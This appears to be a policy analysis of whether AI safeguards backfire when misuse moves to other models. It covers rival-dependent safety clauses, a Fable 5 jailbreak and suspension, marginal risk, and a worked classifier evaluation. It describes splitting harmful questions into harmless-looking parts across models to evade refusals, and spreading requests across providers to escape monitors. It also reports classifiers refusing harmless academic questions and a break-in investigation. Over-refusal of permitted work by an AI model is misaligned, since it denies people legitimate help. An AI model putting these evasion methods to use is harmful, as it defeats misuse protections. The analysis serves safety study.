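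Setting a minimum for both companies prevents the generalist from withdrawing. In the last row of the table, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. This is because each company benefits from the other's investment but has too little reason to invest more itself, and the rules commit both to investing more.

Laufer and colleagues' main example has one generalist and three specialists, and includes performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe than they would be without regulation and lowers the combined safety of all three. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the generalist prevents this backfire effect and makes the least safe product safer. Regulating only the generalist slightly improves all three products.

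They find that the effect occurs in many settings, as long as without regulation the generalist would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. The effect also depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Customers must be willing to pay more for safer products, and penalties must be strict enough that everyone complies. The specialist must also be able to replace whatever safety the generalist leaves out. That seems doubtful when the missing safety is resistance to jailbreaks, which a small company building a medical app probably can't add on its own.

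The model also gives little support to the Collective Intelligence Project's argument. In the simple version without regulation, the specialist adds the same amount of safety no matter how safe the generalist's AI model is. The specialist adds less in response to a safer AI model only when a legal minimum determines how safe the product will be, and then the product still meets that minimum.

The Californian and European laws place duties on model developers, so the result about weak rules on specialists alone doesn't cover them. It is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, because a lenient law of this kind could give model developers a reason to do less about safety.

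### Clauses that depend on rivals

Competing developers can gain more directly from looser rules, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. A rival that skips such monitoring can use the savings to make its models better or cheaper.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, allows for this pressure. If another company releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets four conditions:

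- It must rigorously confirm that the other company has done this.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause in an article that cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. Critics fear a race to the bottom, in which each company uses another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to prevent this.

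The condition that OpenAI keep its safeguards better than a careless rival's would help, because the rival could not use the same clause to lower its own safeguards in response. But the clause could let every careful company drop almost to the level of the least careful one, which may have made no promises. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the increase in risk is meaningful, and several changes that each seem negligible could add up.

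There is a reasonable case for some clause of this kind, because OpenAI's safeguards do less good once attackers can use an equally capable, unprotected model elsewhere. OpenAI has also promised to announce any relaxation, whereas a company that had promised never to relax its safeguards might do so quietly. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause. The company was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's highest level of hacking capability.

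OpenAI had tightened its safeguards the month before. After the Hugging Face attack and early signs of what Astra could do, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters there was great urgency to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So a company can become more careful even when it expects rivals to catch up. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident and test results, so this doesn't show how it would respond to a careless competitor.

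Google DeepMind's policy has changed in the opposite direction in one respect. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the policy's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. The corresponding passage of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer includes that warning, but still says that some measures protect society only if all relevant companies take them.

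Rivals' weak safeguards can still affect whether Google releases a model. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers which other models are publicly available. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, which promises to announce a change and to stay ahead of the rival, Google attaches no such conditions to this reasoning. Outsiders might not notice if this reasoning decided whether a model was released, because, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out, the policy relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

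### Anthropic's decision not to act alone

Anthropic made the largest change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

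The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. In a *Time* interview quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

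This is the strong form of the backfire argument, applied to a pause in development instead of a filter. It holds only if the careful company's absence would do more harm than its models would have done. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, so it has no direct evidence that a pause would backfire. Anthropic would also lose a great deal of money by pausing, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully, though not to think it false.

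Critics also object to the way Anthropic changed its mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the new version of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Breaking one promise could make Anthropic's others harder to believe. If a rival is willing to be careful only as long as Anthropic is, it needs to believe what Anthropic says it will do.

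Anthropic has kept some of its commitments. It says it will maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, or stronger ones, whatever other companies do. These include the classifiers and the controls on who can get exemptions from them. The argument about pausing wouldn't justify removing these protections, because a company can run a classifier for biology and still compete.

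It also makes some promises that depend on rivals but lead to more caution. The two strictest apply to models capable enough to automate Anthropic's research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary.

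Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even if a competitor were close behind and careless, but it doesn't promise to. If it released a model despite high industry-wide risk, and justified this partly by the risk from other companies' models, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison played a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the risk report.

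OpenAI has also begun to argue that companies can't solve this problem separately. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for leading developers to jointly pace the most advanced AI, and for governments to change those developers' incentives and help monitor them. This would address Anthropic's worry, since a company would have much less reason to fear a pause that also applied to its rivals.

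### Safeguards that spread

Developers have also copied each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its frontier safety policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind became the third of the leading developers to adopt one in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA, among others.

Similar policies don't prove imitation, because companies could have responded separately to the same risks or to pressure from governments. But OpenAI acknowledges some influences in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework*. It produces reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, a practice it says "parallels" Anthropic's. Meta's policy partly informed OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

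Anthropic has also promised that if a competitor has a significantly better way of reducing one of its main risks, and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It won't necessarily delay a release to do so. OpenAI's clause does almost the opposite, since it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are worse.

Laws can spread these practices to companies that wouldn't have adopted them voluntarily. GovAI notes that company policies became a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a requirement to meet and exceed best practice. If regulators enforce that standard, one developer's improvement could raise the requirements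 for all the other signatories.

Legal duties may also be harder to relax than voluntary ones. A company presumably can't excuse itself from California's law because a competitor has been careless. OpenAI's clause about rivals is in its older voluntary policy. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

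However, publishing a policy is the practice that has spread most visibly, and it doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. METR's list includes xAI, although xAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

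## How to judge a safeguard by its effect on all models

### The suspension of Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both. The order came at 5:21 pm and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting once a minute that evening, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm.

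The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The concern stemmed from the report in which Amazon's researchers described getting Fable 5 to point out software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained the classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also raises more false alarms. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

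Whether the jailbreak mattered depends on whether one looks at Fable 5 alone or at all the models an attacker could use. Researchers got past Fable 5's safeguard, and the new classifier almost completely closed that gap. But the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, so closing the gap took almost nothing away from them. Anthropic even sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws. When displacement to other models offsets nearly all of a safeguard's benefit, even a little harm from refusing harmless requests is enough to make the safeguard do more harm than good.

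Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor, and it ran the comparison itself. The comparison also doesn't address another worry the government may have had, that a trick exposing only minor abilities today might help someone find a trick that exposes serious ones. But if any narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a model, since, as Anthropic points out, every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks.

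### Marginal risk

Anthropic's comparison was an informal estimate of marginal risk, the harm a model or jailbreak adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating it for open-weight models. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
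2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two threats. The first was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools and fix the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, so they judged the marginal risk low. The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for decades, but anyone could now tune an open-weight image model to a particular person and run it on a phone. They judged this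 marginal risk considerable, because existing defences were weak and people had already been harmed.

An estimate like this soon goes out of date. Open-weight models are far better at hacking now than in February 2024, when the paper appeared. The low estimate also relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. Safeguards can undermine that assumption. For example, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

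Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

The method can also assess a safeguard by comparing the same model with and without it. The result should be in deaths, break-ins or money, because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the model's benefits and any danger nobody has thought of.

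### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert hackers |
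| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or its finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores sets one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

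Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose that in December 2021 no other tool could find Log4Shell, and a jailbreak led a model to discover it. That jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the score is lower today because the baseline, meaning what people can do without the jailbreak, has risen.

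The June jailbreak's capability gain would be zero or close to it, based on Anthropic's account. A government using the scale would have had a reason to ask for the comparison with other models before suspending Fable 5. But the scale treats all available tools alike, whether or not a host monitors their users.

The scale also measures only the jailbreak, not the side effects of fixing it. A developer could not tell from the score that a new classifier would block thousands of harmless requests to stop a jailbreak rated CJS-0.

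### A baseline that keeps rising

In the Log4Shell example, the baseline rose because defenders learned to detect the flaw. The baseline also rises when a rival releases a more dangerous model, so the score falls even though the world has become less safe. The main objection to marginal risk is that if every developer measures its models against everyone else's, each release can look acceptable while total risk increases.

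Suppose each company will release a model if it adds no more than 5 percent to the risk from models already available. Fifteen such releases can double the total risk, even though every company has followed its rule and none has done anything it would recognise as dangerous.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Meta's framework went furthest in one respect, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Read literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

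The law may allow something similar. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) discusses a reading of the EU's AI Act under which a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. Under that reading, even a high risk would not count if it were equally high in both.

Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause it. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that owner's mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they caused together.

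Marginal risk also becomes a worse guide as the danger grows. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be at least about a tenth of the total. A commenter objects with an example of three developers who are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is then 99.2 percent, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96 percent, so each developer's marginal risk is about a thirtieth of the total. If each were only 1 percent likely to cause a disaster, that share would be about a third. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the example makes marginal risk look worse as a guide, because each developer's share of the total risk seems smallest when disaster is almost certain.

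Companies also tend to underestimate how much risk they add. Williams and colleagues point out that matching a rival's weak safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since attackers can combine models with different strengths.

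The argument hardly applies to accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms people who didn't want such advice and wouldn't have looked for it elsewhere, so each additional chatbot that gives it harms more people. A safeguard against accidents therefore loses much less of its benefit to displacement than a safeguard against deliberate misuse.

### Fixed baselines, ceilings and joint accounting

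One reply is to hold the baseline constant. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models now available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use, and the paper recommends that they clearly state which one they are using. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in one of its thresholds for biological weapons, which depends on whether a model could replace expertise that a team would have needed in a world with only the best models of 2023.

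When risk is always compared with a fixed baseline, each comparison includes all the small increases since that baseline. If the companies in the earlier example had refused to let total risk rise more than 50 percent above its starting point, they would have stopped before the ninth release.

But a developer should judge a new safeguard against the alternatives people have now, and use a fixed baseline to decide whether the overall risk has become too high. If no tool of 2023 could have found the flaws in the Amazon report, the June jailbreak would count as a substantial capability gain against a 2023 baseline. That gain would reflect how much AI has changed since 2023, but it would be a poor reason to add the classifier, because people can still use the other models when Fable 5 is blocked.

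*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a stricter rule for open-weight models, under which developers would not justify each release by comparing it with their previous one. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so every mistake would permanently raise the baseline for the next release.

Another reply is to set an absolute ceiling on risk. In the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies or regulators must agree on a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. This is sound in principle, but absolute risk is much harder to estimate than a difference between two models, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened. A company can also loosen a ceiling it has set for itself. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, describes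 a developer that had promised not to release any model it rated "high" risk. The developer later revised this promise to allow the release of such models with safeguards that reduce the risk, and it disclosed the change.

Separate ceilings on each company's risk don't limit the total risk either. If ten companies each kept their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe in a given year would be almost 10 percent.

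Joint accounting means adding up the risk from every developer. AIGI's *Gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), a record of a meeting held by an Oxford research group, observes that research on risk management mostly looks at individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. Anthropic's policy starts from the same idea. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic should acknowledge in its new risk reports when a model poses a serious absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

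No one can yet add up different companies' risk figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies lack a common baseline, so their figures don't measure the same thing. A regulator could require a common baseline and would also have the authority to act on the total. If companies calculated the total voluntarily, they would still have to agree on who should cut back when it was too high. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers' policies use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

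### Tests that give the attacker several models

Ordinary tests of a safeguard give the attacker one model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker both a weak model that runs on his own computer and answers anything, and a strong hosted model that refuses dangerous requests. The paper defines misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with both models minus the share he completes with the weak model alone.

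Most existing safety tests couldn't measure this because an internet search or a weak uncensored model could solve most of the tasks. Brown and colleagues needed questions that a weak model would get wrong, a strong model would refuse, and an equally strong model without safeguards could answer. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

The simulated attacker split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent these to the strong model, and had the weak model combine the answers. GPT-5 got 1.3 percent of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7 percent, and the improved version of splitting raised it to 50.6 percent. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing. Splitting didn't help with harmless questions that a strong model would answer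 directly, so the higher score seems to have come from avoiding refusals.

A conventional test would have counted GPT-5's refusals and concluded that it was almost perfectly protected. But Brown and colleagues used a small sample of 50 multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it. Their weak model, with 7 billion parameters, was also far behind today's open-weight models. If a current open-weight model could answer the questions alone, the hosted model would provide less uplift, and protecting it would have less benefit.

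Brown and colleagues also tested a monitor that stores a user's most suspicious requests and evaluates them together. With a larger model doing the evaluation, its accuracy score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests. The monitor also has to identify which requests come from the same user, so someone who split the requests among three companies might escape notice at all of them.

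To measure a safeguard's effect, testers would run the experiment twice with the same weak model, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. If the attacker succeeded 60 percent of the time without the safeguard and 50 percent with it, the safeguard would prevent a sixth of the attacker's successes, regardless of the refusal rate. Testers need several models, realistic tasks and a version of the hosted model without the safeguard, though usually only the developer has that version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that leading companies rarely evaluate both versions and recommends requiring them to report the results to approved government bodies.

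A test like this could show that a safeguard achieves nothing, but probably not that it backfires, because taking away one of an attacker's tools seldom makes the others work better. The harm that could push the offset above 100 percent comes mostly from defenders being refused help, less careful rivals and unmonitored use, none of which the test includes.

### Evidence from real use

Researchers can also study what people did when a safeguard changed or a model became unavailable. The June suspension looks like a good opportunity because Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone at a known minute, for reasons unrelated to how much misuse there was that week. If requests to other models jumped that night, the suspension was very likely the cause.

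Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so there was hardly any normal use to compare with. Its return is also hard to study because Anthropic introduced the new classifier and usage limits for subscribers at about the same time. An outage also shows where people go when they lose a whole model, which may be quite different from what they do after one refusal.

A more useful case might be August, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier while the model stayed available. Researchers could check whether biologists then moved back from other models. Anthropic has records of what it blocked, but only the other providers know whether those users left them.

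Outsiders can measure at least a safeguard's refusals. In a June test by seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. Anyone could repeat the test with the same questions after each update, though exam questions may not resemble what people normally ask.

The method used to date a change can itself introduce bias. *Outcome-Triggered Treatment Timing and Spurious Event-Study Dynamics* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) examines a study of whether researchers write more papers after they start using language models. That study dated each person's start to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. But someone who submits five papers in a month is more likely to be flagged than someone who submits one, so the months recorded as starts would be unusually productive even if the detector flagged abstracts at random.

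A study of whether refusals push attackers to another model could overstate the effect if it dated each switch to the first time the second model's host caught the attacker. Attackers are most likely to be caught when they are most active, so misuse would seem to surge on the second model around that date whether or not a refusal had sent them there. Researchers should use a date that doesn't depend on the attackers' behaviour, such as the day a classifier went live on the first model. Even then, if the developer introduced the classifier because misuse had just peaked, misuse on that model would probably have fallen anyway.

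Records covering several providers would directly show users switching models after a refusal. OpenRouter could see an account send a request to a second model moments after the first refused it, but it would have to do the study itself or let researchers read the text of those exchanges. Elsewhere, each company has records only of its own users. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models normally can't see how people use them, though dedicated hosting services know which models they are running.

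Hosts could give a trusted third party coded fingerprints of the requests they refuse. The third party could then tell when someone sent an identical request to another host, without seeing the text. This would miss anyone who changed the wording. Hosts would also have to set this up in advance, because they may not keep their records for long. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and some business customers disliked even that.

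Incident tracking counts frauds, break-ins or fake images whatever tool the attacker used, so in principle it also captures misuse that moves to a private computer. Victims, police forces, insurers and security companies have most of the data, but they can rarely tell which model an attacker used, or whether he used one. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and similar harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Incident records are therefore much more useful for checking whether total harm is rising than for attributing a change to one company's safeguard.

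### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer's hosted model helps people find software flaws, and the developer is considering a classifier that would block these requests. The developer wants to know how the classifier would affect the number of serious break-ins over six months, at any organisation and using any model. The classifier backfires if there are more of these break-ins with it than there would have been without it.

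The developer turns the classifier on for a random half of its customers. For the other half, the comparison group, the classifier only records what it would have blocked, and the model answers as before. The developer keeps monitoring both groups and bans anyone it catches. It assigns people by verified payment details, so that a blocked user can't easily open a new account in the comparison group. This design is defensible for requests that the model already answers, but it would not be for a classifier against biological weapons.

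The developer can now estimate each quantity in the formula for a safeguard's effect. It scales up the figures to estimate what would happen if the classifier covered all the developer's customers.

| Quantity | How the developer estimates it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N, malicious attempts refused | Reviewers read a sample of blocked requests | 2,000 |
| hA, break-ins per attempt on this model | Investigators follow up attempts in the comparison group | 0.005 |
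| s, share of attempts that move | Other hosts look for the same users and tasks | 70% |
| hB, break-ins per attempt elsewhere | A misuse test with several models | 0.004 |
| M, harmless requests refused | The same sample of blocked requests | 198,000 |
| c, break-ins per harmless refusal | A survey of customers in both groups | 0.00001 |
| E, indirect effects | Expert judgement | −1 to +3 |

The classifier would block 200,000 requests. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and judge 20 to be malicious, or 1 percent, which gives estimates of N and M. Because they found only 20, the true N could plausibly be from about 1,200 to 3,100.

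Investigators can't trace every malicious request to its outcome, so estimates of hA depend partly on expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from historical frequencies and past cases, then asking specialists to review the estimates. It also describes a check on the review, in which three of the twelve probabilities sent to one cybersecurity expert were deliberately falsified. The developer could do the same. If hA is 0.005, one attempt in 200 leads to a break-in, so the safeguard directly prevents 10 break-ins.

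The developer needs its competitors' help to estimate s, the share of refused attempts that move elsewhere because of the refusal. The competitors find that 75 percent of the refused attempts continue on another service. In a comparison group of similar attempts that were not refused, 5 percent also continue on another service, so the estimate of s is the difference, 70 percent. This is probably an underestimate, because the competitors can't see anyone who switched to a private computer.

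In the misuse test, attackers using the best alternative succeed four-fifths as often as with the original model, which gives an hB of 0.004. Displacement therefore causes 5.6 break-ins. The survey asks customers whether a refusal delayed them in fixing a flaw, and experts estimate that one in 100,000 refusals of harmless requests leads to a break-in, or about 2 in total. Before indirect effects, the net change is −10 + 5.6 + 2, or −2.4 break-ins, so the added break-ins offset 76 percent of the reduction.

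Comparing the two groups can't measure E, because both are affected if a rival copies the classifier or if customers who trust it stop checking their own code. The experts' range of −1 to +3 for E puts the final result between −3.4 and +0.6. The classifier probably prevents a few break-ins, but it would increase them if E were above 2.4. If there were only 1,200 malicious attempts, an E of 0.7 would be enough to cause an increase.

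Counting break-ins before and after the classifier was introduced would not show whether it backfires. If incident trackers recorded 5,000 break-ins in six months, chance alone could easily move the total by 100 in either direction, which would hide an effect of two or three. Testing the model alone would be no better, because the classifier would have blocked the same 2,000 malicious attempts whether or not it backfires.

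The developer would also have to repeat the evaluation as other models improved. Suppose a year later the best alternative is as useful to attackers as the original model, and 80 percent of refused attempts move to it. Displacement would then cause 8 break-ins and refusals of harmless requests another 2, cancelling the direct benefit of 10. The classifier would still turn away as many attackers as before, but the developer would have good reason to narrow it or switch it off.
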